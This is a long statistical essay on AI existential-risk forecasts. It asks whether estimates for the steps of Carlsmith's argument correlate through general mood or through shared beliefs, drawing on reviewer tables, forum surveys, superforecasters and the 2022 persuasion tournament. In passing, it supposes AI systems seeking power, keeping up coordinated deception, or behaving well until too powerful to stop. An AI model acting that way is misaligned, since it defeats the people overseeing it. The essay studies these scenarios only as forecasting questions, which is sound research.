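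Sometimes beliefs correlate in the opposite direction from the one consistency would suggest. Someone who thinks animals have rights has a broad idea of which beings can have them, and so has some reason to think that fetuses do too. But Huemer observes that supporters of animal rights are less likely to oppose abortion.

He considers the more flattering explanation that clusters form because some people are good at finding the truth. That would explain one cluster of correct beliefs but not an opposite cluster, because people who are bad at finding the truth should make scattered errors instead of reliably choosing the wrong answer.

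Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), developed this point with the example of a physics quiz. Physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, while other people's would vary widely. If political partisans are right about every disputed issue, their opponents must be wrong about every one, which calls for a special explanation. Joshi thinks it more likely that something other than the truth produced both clusters of political views. He therefore thinks partisans on both sides should be less confident.

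The evidence for clustering depends heavily on who answers. Joshi cites a survey of 406 online participants on nine issues, and the correlations he reports between pairs of issues were mostly around 0.4. A single dimension accounted for 44% of the variation, about what a correlation of 0.37 between every pair would produce. But Econlib's *Plus Noise* (2015) gives a correlation of only 0.02 between views on gun control and abortion in the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. Joshi also cites research showing that the views of highly educated white Americans fit a single left–right scale better than those of the population as a whole. Heninger's impression could similarly be right about people who often debate AI risk but wrong about AI researchers in general.

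Joshi makes an exception for cases where one principle lies behind all the disputed positions, saying that the clustering then raises no special problem. An engineer who believes that gravity on the Moon is 2.62 m/s² instead of 1.62 will get one landing calculation after another wrong, because the calculations share that mistaken premise. A mistake about something that affects several steps of AI risk, such as the difficulty of alignment, would have the same effect on the estimates for those steps.

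Brian Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, replied that being in a cluster can be evidence of being right, even if the issues are unrelated. In his model, everyone is somewhat better than chance at each question, and some people think independently while others copy all their answers from an opinion leader. With six yes-or-no questions and a 60% chance of getting each one right, an independent thinker gets all six right 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, of the time. Any particular pattern with one mistake has a 3.1% chance, and the pattern with six mistakes has a 0.4% chance. The fully correct pattern is therefore the most common one among independent thinkers, and they cluster around it. Other clusters form around opinion leaders who made mistakes. A person at the centre of one of two clusters has roughly an even chance of being right about everything, compared with 4.7% for an independent thinker.

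This helps members of a cluster more than it helps someone interpreting a panel of AI forecasters. In Hedden's model, all but one of the clusters come from copying, and when two clusters disagree on a question, a person with no other evidence should be only about 50% confident in either answer. People must also beat chance on every question for the model to apply, which is hard to check for events that have never happened.

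Hedden suggests one way to recognise copying. Independent thinkers scatter around the correct pattern, with many people one or two answers away from it, while followers match their leader exactly. If dozens of AI forecasters gave nearly identical sets of answers, it would be natural to suspect copying. But Hedden warns that people who copy only some of a leader's answers would scatter too.

People can also cluster because they have seen different evidence. Joshi thinks this partly explains political polarisation, and a writer in Phenomenal World argued that the choices of information that drive it are not irrational. An engineer at an AI company and a safety researcher probably read different things and hear from different colleagues. Their answers could differ in the same direction on every step even if both reasoned well from what they had read.

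### Whether the mood or the conclusion comes first

The economist Tyler Cowen named a related error in *The fallacy of mood affiliation* (2011). He thought people first choose a mood, such as optimism about economic growth, then collect views that match it and use the mood to justify them. One of his examples is people who know that air and water have become cleaner and so dismiss well-grounded reports of particular environmental problems, because they feel an urgent need to counter any pessimism.

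David Henderson wrote on Econlib in 2019 that Cowen had found a real fallacy but described it wrongly. He argued that people rarely choose their moods, which tend to come from their views about the world. In most of Cowen's examples, Henderson thought, people have reached a conclusion, possibly on good evidence, and then dismiss whatever seems to contradict it.

The two accounts place the error in AI forecasts differently. In Cowen's account, the mood comes before the step estimates and can distort all of them. In Henderson's, a forecaster might reach a well-supported conclusion that alignment is hard and only then start to dismiss reassuring evidence about the other steps. Her answer to step 3 would be sound, but her other answers would be too high. The answers would be correlated under either account, and a mixture is possible, since a conclusion can cause a mood that then affects other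 conclusions.

Gregory Lewis describes a similar warning sign in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that the opera is best for that too. The best option for one purpose is usually not the best for another, so his enthusiasm for opera is probably influencing his second judgment. Similarly, a forecaster who finds that the answers to all the uncertain questions about AI are alarming, or all reassuring, has reason to check her work. She might still be right, because questions about AI risk can have more in common than opera and human welfare do.

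### Which steps are unrelated enough

Because of Joshi's exception, the argument from unrelated beliefs applies much better to some pairs of Carlsmith's steps than to others. Hedden calls two claims unrelated if they are probabilistically independent given the evidence that bears directly on them, leaving aside evidence about who believes what. Forecasters already estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so a link between two answers must come from something those steps leave open, such as exactly how hard alignment is or how competent governments are. The table applies this test to six of the 15 possible pairs.

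| Pair of steps | Beliefs that could affect both answers | Would a strong correlation be suspicious? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty and power-seeking | How hard alignment is | No |
| Power-seeking and disempowerment | How hard alignment is, and how well institutions respond to warnings | No |
| Incentives and disempowerment | Whether competition overrides caution | Slightly |
| Possibility and alignment difficulty | How soon advanced AI arrives, and how much time that leaves for safety research | Unclear |
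| Incentives and catastrophe | Almost none | Yes |
| Possibility and catastrophe | Almost none | Yes |

The last two pairs are the most clearly unrelated because step 6 is largely a question about value, and the answer depends little on the cost of building powerful AI or the profits from selling it.

In practice, these pairs may be the least informative. If most forecasters are as sure of step 6 as Carlsmith was, their answers will vary too little to show much correlation with anything, and step 1 now has a similar problem. That leaves mainly the middle steps, where a shared cause is most plausible.

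Even when steps share a driver, a consistent person won't necessarily be pessimistic about all of them. Joshi notes that people who agree that helping the worst-off is important can still disagree about the minimum wage, because economists dispute whether it helps the worst-off. Similarly, two people who agree that alignment is very hard can disagree about what would happen next. One may expect AI systems to misbehave early and obviously, so that governments step in before the damage spreads, while the other may expect them to behave well until they are too powerful to stop. The first person has a reason to give a high estimate for step 3 and a low one for step 5.

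Some of the questions on Korzekwa's list could be more revealing than the steps themselves. A person who is gloomy about everything might expect progress in computing to stall, which would be reassuring about AI risk. If the people most worried about AI were also the most confident that computing will keep getting cheaper, general gloom would explain their answers poorly. A feeling specific to AI, or a belief that technology advances quickly, would explain them better.

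## The probabilities people gave for each step

Heninger, Korzekwa and Kokotajlo argued mostly from impressions, but between 2021 and 2023 three groups gave a probability for every step of Carlsmith's argument or a close variant of it. The groups were reviewers of his report, people from online forums where AI risk is a common topic, and superforecasters. Their estimates are now dated, especially for the first step, but they can still show whether people who gave a high probability for one step also gave high probabilities for the others.

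### Nine reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, computer scientists and others to review a draft of the report. Carlsmith collected their comments and probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which omits an academic economist who declined to publish a review there. Nine of the twelve reviewers he listed gave a number for all six steps. The last column of the table shows the product of each person's answers.

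| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
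| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave probabilities above the group's average for every step, as one would expect if a general outlook shaped their estimates. Nobody was below average on every step. Even Thorstad, whose overall probability was by far the lowest, was above average on the possibility and catastrophe steps.

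A correlation of 1 means that answers to two steps rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. The correlations below are calculated from the table, and Carlsmith did not report them. Of the 15 pairs of steps, 12 correlate positively, and the average correlation is about 0.30. With only nine people, chance often produces correlations of that size. A pair needs a correlation of about 0.67 to pass the usual 5% test, meaning unrelated answers would produce a correlation that strong less than 5% of the time.

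Only the estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment pass the test, with a correlation of 0.91. They also pass a stricter test that accounts for the number of pairs compared. Leaving out Thorstad, who gave both steps tiny probabilities, lowers the correlation to 0.86. Adding the philosopher David Wallace, who answered both questions but not the one about catastrophe, lowers it to 0.81.

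The difficulty of alignment bears on both steps, so a consistent view of AI could easily produce this link. The reviewers' comments suggest another possible cause, *warning shots*, which are smaller failures that alert people to the danger while they can still act. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots, and that suitable ones could fail to occur in many ways. Nanda wanted Carlsmith to treat them as a separate variable. Aschenbrenner thought that people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. Views like these could explain the correlation without mood, but the comments don't rule mood out, since a gloomy person may find gloomy reasons more convincing.

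Several reviewers gave answers that a uniform mood would not produce. Thorstad gave 75% to possibility, 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 98% to catastrophe. His very low answers were for the steps he had doubts about. He wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and he doubted that humanity would lose its power permanently.

Wallace gave the possibility step 10%, the lowest figure from any reviewer, and the power-seeking step 95%, the highest. He suspected that learning how to build such systems is closely connected with learning to understand their goals. If so, the first step makes the third less likely, and this dependence between events lowers the overall risk.

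Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave 80% to alignment difficulty, 10% to power-seeking and 90% to disempowerment. The 10% reflects optimism that warning shots would lead people to prevent expensive failures. Someone with that optimism could still think disempowerment likely if the failures happened anyway, because the safeguards must then have been useless. A second anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, gave more than 99% to possibility and more than 80% to power-seeking, but far less than 1% to disempowerment.

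In a group this small, one person's unusual answers can create or hide a correlation. The correlation between incentives and alignment difficulty is 0.38, but it falls to −0.29 without Thorstad's answers. The correlation between alignment difficulty and power-seeking is 0.35, but it rises to 0.82 without Anonymous 1's.

Estimates for possibility and catastrophe correlate at 0.60, but at only 0.23 without Aschenbrenner. The two steps have almost no reason to be linked, so a correlation between them could be a sign of general mood, though much of this one comes from his answers. He gave catastrophe only 50% because he thought the values of uncorrected AI systems would probably be only subtly wrong, and might even be better than human values. He happened to combine this unusual view about ethics with a low estimate for possibility. Estimates for incentives and catastrophe, the other pair with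 little reason to be linked, correlate at −0.23.

Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities together and averaging the nine results gives 11.2%. Averaging the probabilities for each step first and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%, which ignores the tendency of high answers to come from the same people. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for nearly three-quarters of the 11.2%, and without them the two figures are 3.9% and 2.8%. Much of the apparent general factor among the reviewers therefore comes from these two people, who gave high probabilities across the steps.

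### Forty-two forum readers

Alex Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, collected a larger set of answers in 2022 for *Dissolving AI Risk*. He surveyed readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the 42 who responded, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

Bates's six steps differ slightly from Carlsmith's. He asked people to assume that advanced AI had been invented, so he dropped the step about whether it would be possible. He also added a step stating that nobody would deliberately give the AI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity, to count only catastrophes from AI that people had lost control of. He acknowledged that some of his questions were ambiguous and that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant.

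The added step helps detect mood because a high answer reflects confidence in people, even though it raises the estimated risk from out-of-control AI. Someone who was gloomy about AI in general would presumably expect deliberate misuse and give a low answer. When asked directly, the self-described experts put the total risk at 39.1%, compared with 23.2% for the whole sample. Yet they were also more confident that nobody would misuse AI in this way (69.3% compared with 62.5%).

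On most of the other steps, the experts' average estimates were close to those of the whole sample. The main exception was disempowerment, which the experts put at 75.9% and the whole sample at 57.0%. The experts seem to have disagreed with the others mostly about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. However, moods could still vary among individuals within each group, which these averages don't show.

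When a reader questioned whether the steps were independent, Bates posted the correlations between people's answers. He found more statistically significant correlations than chance would produce, and most of them involved alignment. A shared cause could explain why they cluster there, whereas a general outlook should affect the other steps too. But Bates also found more positive correlations than negative ones, which he took as some evidence of a general factor of optimism.

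A different count suggests that a few people were very optimistic throughout. Bates reported that five respondents gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two such answers, two gave three, and one gave four. Three people therefore gave ten of the 19 low answers. If the 19 had been scattered at random among 42 people answering six questions each, we would expect only about 0.3 people to have three or more. These three may have been generally optimistic, had a strong argument against the whole scenario, or tended to give extreme answers.

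The correlations mattered to Bates because his method mixed people's answers. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, and it then multiplied the six answers. It repeated this 5,000 times. A forecast might combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of disempowerment, so the method lost any correlation between the two. Bates warned that it was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

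One reader suggested comparing the totals produced by keeping each person's answers together with those produced by mixing answers from different people. If people's answers to different steps were unrelated, both methods should give about the same range of totals. Bates got an average of 17.3% with the answers kept together and about 9.7% with them mixed, though missing answers may account for part of the difference. He concluded that correlation might be lowering his result by roughly half, which he thought acceptable when the uncertainty spanned a factor of ten or more.

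The same reader asked whether that correlation was worth keeping, since mixing removes both errors in reasoning and the real structure of the problem. The survey can't show whether Bates's method removed mostly errors or mostly real structure.

Mixing also gives more influence to people with extreme answers. Someone who gives three extremely low answers lowers only one overall forecast if each person's answers stay together, but can lower many if the answers are mixed. After a reader raised this problem, Bates removed the most extreme answers to each question, and his main estimate, a geometric mean of the odds, rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

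### Superforecasters

The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters to answer Carlsmith's questions and listed ten of them as AI experts. The 21 forecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. They then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added estimates, and gave their final answers in May 2023. The table compares the median answers from both rounds with Carlsmith's original figures.

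| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters' final answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Carlsmith noted in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the forecasters' final answers were higher than his on the first three steps and much lower on the last three. A group that was just more cheerful about AI would have given lower answers on all six. Between the two rounds, the medians also rose for the first three steps and fell for the last three. However, the two rounds didn't have exactly the same participants, and AI had made visible progress in between.

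The individual answers from the first round can show whether the same people were high or low throughout, which medians can't. Twenty of the 21 superforecasters gave a number for every step. The average correlation between their answers for different steps, calculated in the same way as for the reviewers, is 0.01. Six of the 15 pairs of steps correlate positively and nine negatively, and none reaches 0.44, the threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level with 20 people. Using ranks instead of percentages, which reduces the influence of extreme answers, also gives an average of about zero.

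Estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment correlate at only 0.17 here, compared with 0.91 among the reviewers. Possibility and catastrophe correlate at −0.19, and incentives and catastrophe at −0.07. A strong general outlook should have made all three correlations clearly positive.

Combining two different groups can hide a correlation as well as create one. On average, the AI experts gave alignment difficulty a probability of 65%, compared with 38% from the other ten forecasters. But the experts gave lower probabilities for power-seeking (22% compared with 44%) and catastrophe (38% compared with 83%). Adjusting for the differences between the groups raises the average correlation only to 0.05.

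Among the AI experts, the answers on disempowerment and catastrophe stand out, with a correlation of 0.82. Carlsmith regards the last step, catastrophe, as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. An expert who gave it 0.1% may instead have treated it as one more unlikely event, which would make it similar to the question about disempowerment. This explanation is a guess, and the correlation is one striking result among many, based on ten people's answers.

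The superforecasters' data also show that a gap between the two ways of averaging can arise without a general factor. The average of their 20 products is 1.5%, and the product of their average probabilities for each step is 0.9%. One person, who gave at least 85% to every step except disempowerment, accounts for almost the whole gap. Without that person, the figures are 0.71% and 0.70%.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment are more strongly correlated among the reviewers than among the superforecasters. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.63 to 0.98 for the reviewers and from −0.29 to 0.57 for the superforecasters. Neither group is a random sample, so these intervals don't show how common the link is among forecasters in general.

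Several of the reviewers had spent years on AI risk, and might have developed more connected views than the superforecasters or become more attached to a side. The data might also be too limited to reveal weaker correlations, since a study needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The superforecasters' results are therefore better evidence against a strong general factor than against a modest one.

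### The multiple-stage objection

Some reviewers thought that splitting the argument into six steps would make the total probability too low. This criticism, known as the *multiple-stage fallacy*, is that people give the wrong probabilities for the steps, because they don't fully account for the earlier steps or because they avoid answers near 100% even when the evidence supports them. It doesn't dispute the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities.

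Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of Carlsmith's reviewers, used fewer steps. He gave 85% to possibility, 95% to a version of alignment difficulty that didn't assume strong incentives, and 95% to existential catastrophe if such misaligned systems were deployed. These multiply to about 77%.

He also thought that Carlsmith should have split survival into steps instead of catastrophe, because survival requires many things to go right. The choice has a large effect on cautious forecasters' estimates. Someone who never answers above 80% can give a six-step catastrophe at most a 26% chance. If survival requires the six steps instead, they can give survival at most a 26% chance, so their estimate of the risk is at least 74%. One reader of *Dissolving AI Risk* thought that splitting up catastrophe understates the risk, and expected that splitting up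 survival would overstate it just as badly.

One way to look for this bias is to compare a person's direct estimate of the total with the product of their estimates for the steps. Kokotajlo, who shared Soares's concern, gave a total of 65%, although his answers for the steps multiply to 43.5%. Bates's respondents put the risk at 23.2% when he asked directly, and their average answers for the six steps multiply to 18.7%. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The direct estimate is higher in all three cases, as the objection predicts, but the differences are far smaller than the disagreements between people.

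In Good Judgment's final results, the superforecasters' median total was 1%, while their medians for the steps multiply to only 0.2%. This seems to show a larger effect, but the medians for the steps needn't multiply to the median total even if each forecaster's own estimates are consistent. In the first round, the median total was lower than the product of the medians for the steps, at 0.3% compared with 0.9%.

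Comparing each person's own figures avoids that problem. In the first round, most of the superforecasters' totals roughly matched the product of their answers for the individual steps. However, one forecaster gave a total of 15% with answers that multiply to 0.4%, and another gave 5% with answers that multiply to 0.007%. For at least these two, the estimated risk depended heavily on whether they were asked for it directly or step by step.

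Good Judgment added a survey question asking forecasters whether multiplying their estimates gave a different figure from the one they would have given directly, and if so in which direction. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* also reports answers to separate questions with fewer steps. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a broad term for AI with human-level abilities, would exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, loss of control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, twelve times the 0.2% from the six medians, though the longer deadline must explain part of the difference.

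Even a large difference between the direct estimate and the product of the six answers wouldn't show which was better. A direct question lets people account for links between the steps that they would overlook when judging each step separately. But it also asks about catastrophe as a whole, where a general feeling about AI may have the most influence. A close match is ambiguous too, because a forecaster may have multiplied the six answers to get the direct estimate.

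### Wider disagreement at the later steps

If people disagree about one shared driver and take the earlier steps as given, their answers should converge in the later steps. The next table tests this by showing the width, in log-odds, of the range that contains the middle half of each group's answers. This range leaves out extremes such as Thorstad's 0.1%. The table covers the nine reviewers and the 20 superforecasters who answered every question in the first round.

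| Step | Reviewers' middle half | Width in log-odds | Superforecasters' middle half | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 55–75% | 0.9 | 35–90% | 2.8 |
| Incentives | 50–80% | 1.4 | 70–95% | 2.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40–75% | 1.5 | 39–70% | 1.3 |
| Power-seeking | 40–80% | 1.8 | 6–50% | 2.8 |
| Disempowerment | 30–80% | 2.2 | 1–29% | 3.7 |
| Catastrophe | 75–98% | 2.8 | 20–98% | 5.3 |

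The reviewers' disagreement grows at every step. The superforecasters' disagreement narrows over the first three steps but then grows to almost twice its original size. Neither group converges as we would expect if the steps all depended on a single shared factor and people took full account of the earlier steps.

The last step is a poor test because it depends heavily on people's values and some people may have misunderstood it. But disagreement also grows from alignment difficulty to disempowerment, the two steps for which a common cause is most plausible. This may be because people ignored what the earlier steps implied, or because the later steps raise new disagreements, such as about how well governments would respond.

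Mood could also widen the range if it influenced answers to the more speculative questions more strongly. But those answers should then correlate, and the superforecasters' answers on power-seeking and disempowerment have a correlation of −0.02. Separate disagreements about each step therefore seem more likely for that group. The reviewers' answers on the same two steps have a correlation of 0.27, or 0.78 without Anonymous 1, so mood remains a possible explanation for their answers.

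Kokotajlo and Garfinkel were near opposite ends of the reviewers' range, but the size of their disagreement varied from step to step. In log-odds, their estimates for the six steps differed by 2.1, 0.8, 2.8, 2.2, 3.8 and 2.8. They nearly agreed that people would have strong incentives to build powerful AI. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, while Kokotajlo expected alignment to be hard and doubted that civilisation would respond adequately to failures. Neither a constant difference in mood nor a single shared factor would produce gaps like these.

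## Surveys that set AI risk beside other dangers

All six of Carlsmith's steps are about AI, so a forecaster with firm views on AI has reasons to be similarly optimistic or pessimistic about several of them. Estimates for dangers unrelated to AI are a better test of whether general mood plays a part. Believing that alignment is very hard is no reason to expect a large asteroid to hit the Earth, but a generally pessimistic forecaster should expect more trouble from both AI and asteroids. In the one-factor model, asteroid estimates would have a loading of zero if the factor were a belief about alignment, and a positive loading if it were a general outlook.

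Most of the dangers that researchers ask about are more closely related to AI risk than asteroids are. The risks of nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI all depend on how well governments cooperate and how fast technology spreads. A correlation between AI and nuclear estimates is therefore weaker evidence of general mood than a correlation between AI and asteroid estimates would be.

Research on other subjects gives some reason to expect that people have a general outlook on risk. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, who studied how people perceive hazards such as nuclear waste, argued that people differ in general risk sensitivity, with some rating nearly every risk as large and others rating nearly every risk as small. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he reported that this sensitivity, people's attitude to a particular hazard and their specific fear of it together explained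 well over 30% of the variation in perceived risk. General sensitivity was only one of the three factors, and his respondents were rating risks, not forecasting events.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters, collected forecasts from 284 political experts and also asked about their views of the world. One dimension of those views separated optimists about human progress from pessimists, whom he called "boomsters" and "doomsters". Where experts fell on this dimension had little to do with how accurate their forecasts were.

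### The persuasion tournament of 2022

Tetlock later helped to run the largest study that sets AI beside other dangers, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022, ending just before the release of ChatGPT, and involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Ezra Karger, an economist and one of the organisers, described the method in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made private forecasts, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the teams. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

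Every participant estimated the chance of a catastrophe or human extinction from AI, nuclear war and other causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant that at least 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. Participants also answered a random selection from 45 questions about the nearer future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which in 2023 summarised the results of a forecasting tournament, described predictions about risk as "highly correlated across topics". People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapon use. The announcement doesn't report correlation coefficients, or whether the pattern held among superforecasters and experts separately or extended to natural hazards. The organisers asked about biological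 risks only in a survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing engineered diseases could spread dangerous information, according to a summary Rose Hadshar co-wrote with the institute.

Pooling the two groups could have created some of the correlation, depending on how much they differed. The table compares their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100. In the AI and nuclear rows, the experts are specialists in that particular risk.

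| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Experts' median as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Natural hazards, excluding disease | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

A rough calculation suggests that pooling alone would not produce a high correlation. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed about 160 participants' answers and found a huge spread. After he had removed answers of exactly zero, the 95th percentile for AI was 489,000 times the 5th percentile, and for nuclear war it was 5,760 times. If those answers follow a bell curve when measured in powers of ten, their standard deviations are about 1.7 and 1.1. The medians of the two groups differ by 0.90 powers of ten for AI and 0.83 for nuclear war. With two groups of equal size and no correlation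 inside either, the law of total covariance gives

correlation = ¼ × 0.90 × 0.83 ÷ (1.7 × 1.1) = 0.10.

Estimates described as "highly" correlated should have a correlation well above that, so the pattern probably held among individuals within at least one of the groups. This assumes that the institute also compared estimates on a scale of that kind, because with plain percentages a few very high answers could dominate the result.

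### Natural hazards

Experts and superforecasters agreed on natural hazards, which is the clearest sign in the table that something other than general pessimism separated the two groups. If experts were more pessimistic about everything, they should also have given a higher estimate for hazards such as asteroids. Karger had thought before the tournament that experts might be more worried about every risk, and he took this result as evidence against that.

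He also pointed out that forecasters can base calculations on the history of asteroid impacts. Gloom might therefore affect these estimates less than estimates for risks with no historical record. But Grilo found that individual estimates for natural extinction had a wider spread than those for nuclear war, with the 95th percentile 66,500 times the 5th. Evidently the historical record did not bring individual estimates close together, so a general outlook could still have influenced them considerably. The two groups' medians could agree even if, within each group, the people most afraid of AI were also the most afraid of asteroids.

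The size of the gap between experts and superforecasters also depends on the scale. The announcement reported that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points, which makes AI look like a special case. As ratios, their gaps on AI and nuclear extinction are almost the same. An outlook that raised every estimate for a man-made danger about sevenfold would explain both gaps.

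### Other reasons for high estimates across the board

In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked Karger whether general optimism or pessimism might have affected the results. He replied that this was possible, but that people might instead disagree about how fragile the world is. He thought the data could not distinguish the two explanations.

A view about fragility can rest on evidence. One of Karger's examples was whether the world came close to nuclear disaster during the Cold War. A historian who concludes that luck prevented a war has reason to doubt that governments will handle AI or engineered diseases safely, while one who concludes that deterrence worked has reason to be more confident about nuclear weapons, AI and engineered diseases. Neither conclusion has much bearing on asteroids, so beliefs about institutions fit the table fairly well.

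Superforecasters and AI experts also disagreed about economic growth. Superforecasters gave a 2–3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while AI experts gave 25%. Apart from the risks themselves, this was one of the strongest disagreements in the tournament. The difference is hard to attribute to general pessimism, because a pessimist would hardly expect an unprecedented boom. An expectation that AI will become very powerful explains why the experts gave higher estimates for both growth and AI risk.

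Some of that disagreement was about timing. In the survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The medians for superforecasters and experts were 1% and 6% for extinction by 2100, and 3% and 7% for extinction by 2200. The same people's unconditional estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 had been 0.225% and 2%. The experts' estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption, six times with it, and little more than twice when the deadline was also extended to 2200. A constant difference in mood would not shrink like this. However, the definitions varied slightly between the questions, and only 23 experts answered the conditional ones.

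AI could also raise estimates for other dangers by helping to cause them. Suppose that Emma and Frank both put the chance of a catastrophic pandemic at 1% without powerful AI and 3% with it. Emma thinks powerful AI is 90% likely, and Frank thinks it is 20% likely. Emma's overall estimate is

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 1% = 2.8%,

while Frank's, by the same sum, is 1.4%. Emma gives twice Frank's estimate for pandemics because of a disagreement about AI. Some participants also argued that an AI system might itself use biological or nuclear weapons to kill people, and such a scenario could add to a person's estimates under two headings.

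This can explain only part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. In the example, Emma's estimate cannot exceed three times Frank's, because AI only triples the danger. It could explain the whole sevenfold gap on nuclear extinction only if forecasters who agreed on everything else believed that AI makes nuclear extinction more than seven times as likely.

Shared reading could also explain the correlation. Karger recalled an expert who based forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who objected that these were just one philosopher's opinions. Forecasters who copied several of Ord's figures would give correlated answers whatever their own outlook. According to figures quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had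 attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which extinction risks are a common topic.

Ord's own estimates exceed the superforecasters' by very uneven multiples, which does not look like the effect of a uniform mood. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 10% for AI, 26 times the superforecasters' median for extinction; 3.3% for engineered diseases, 330 times their median; and 0.1% for nuclear war, 1.4 times their median. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the multiples differ so much.

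Selection may have weakened the correlation as well as strengthened it. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the risks weren't real. If they had taken part, they would presumably have given very low answers to every question and so strengthened the correlation between answers about different dangers.

### Habits with tiny probabilities

People seldom need to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million. Someone who writes "1%" to mean "very unlikely" will give higher estimates for every danger than someone who writes "0.0001%" to mean the same thing. Karger recounted, for example, that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she called herself an optimist and then gave about 15%.

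People's estimates of extinction risk can fall sharply when they see the probabilities of other rare events. In an experiment with several hundred members of the public, the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were at first 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. The researchers then showed participants the true probabilities of eight to ten rare events and asked again. The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause.

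The first answer fell by a factor of 600,000 and the second by a factor of 750,000. People had learned nothing about AI or any other danger in between, so a change in how they used small numbers moved both estimates by almost the same factor. In a group where some people think in percentages and others in odds of one in a million, that difference alone would create a strong correlation between their estimates for different dangers, even if their moods were the same. The smaller numbers may not have been better estimates, since several people chose the lowest remaining example when the researchers removed the lowest ones from the list.

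An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected the effect to be weaker in the tournament, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities. Nobody had tested this. Grilo's figures suggest that superforecasters have their own habits in using probabilities. Seven participants gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, and ten did so for nuclear extinction. Superforecasters gave 14 of these 17 answers. Grilo supposed that they meant an astronomically low number. If so, someone who uses zero as shorthand for one danger may well do the same for others.

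### Agreement about the near future

A strong general outlook should also affect forecasts about next year. To look for this effect, the organisers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried. The two groups' median forecasts were surprisingly similar on the 45 shorter-run questions, which covered spending on AI and other developments related to the risks.

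This counts against the idea that a gloomy mood affects every forecast, though some of the questions would not have revealed such a mood. A higher forecast for spending on the largest AI training run, for example, isn't obviously good or bad news. Karger offered another explanation, that steady progress and the start of explosive progress look much the same for the first few years. People with very different models of AI could therefore agree about 2024 and disagree about 2100.

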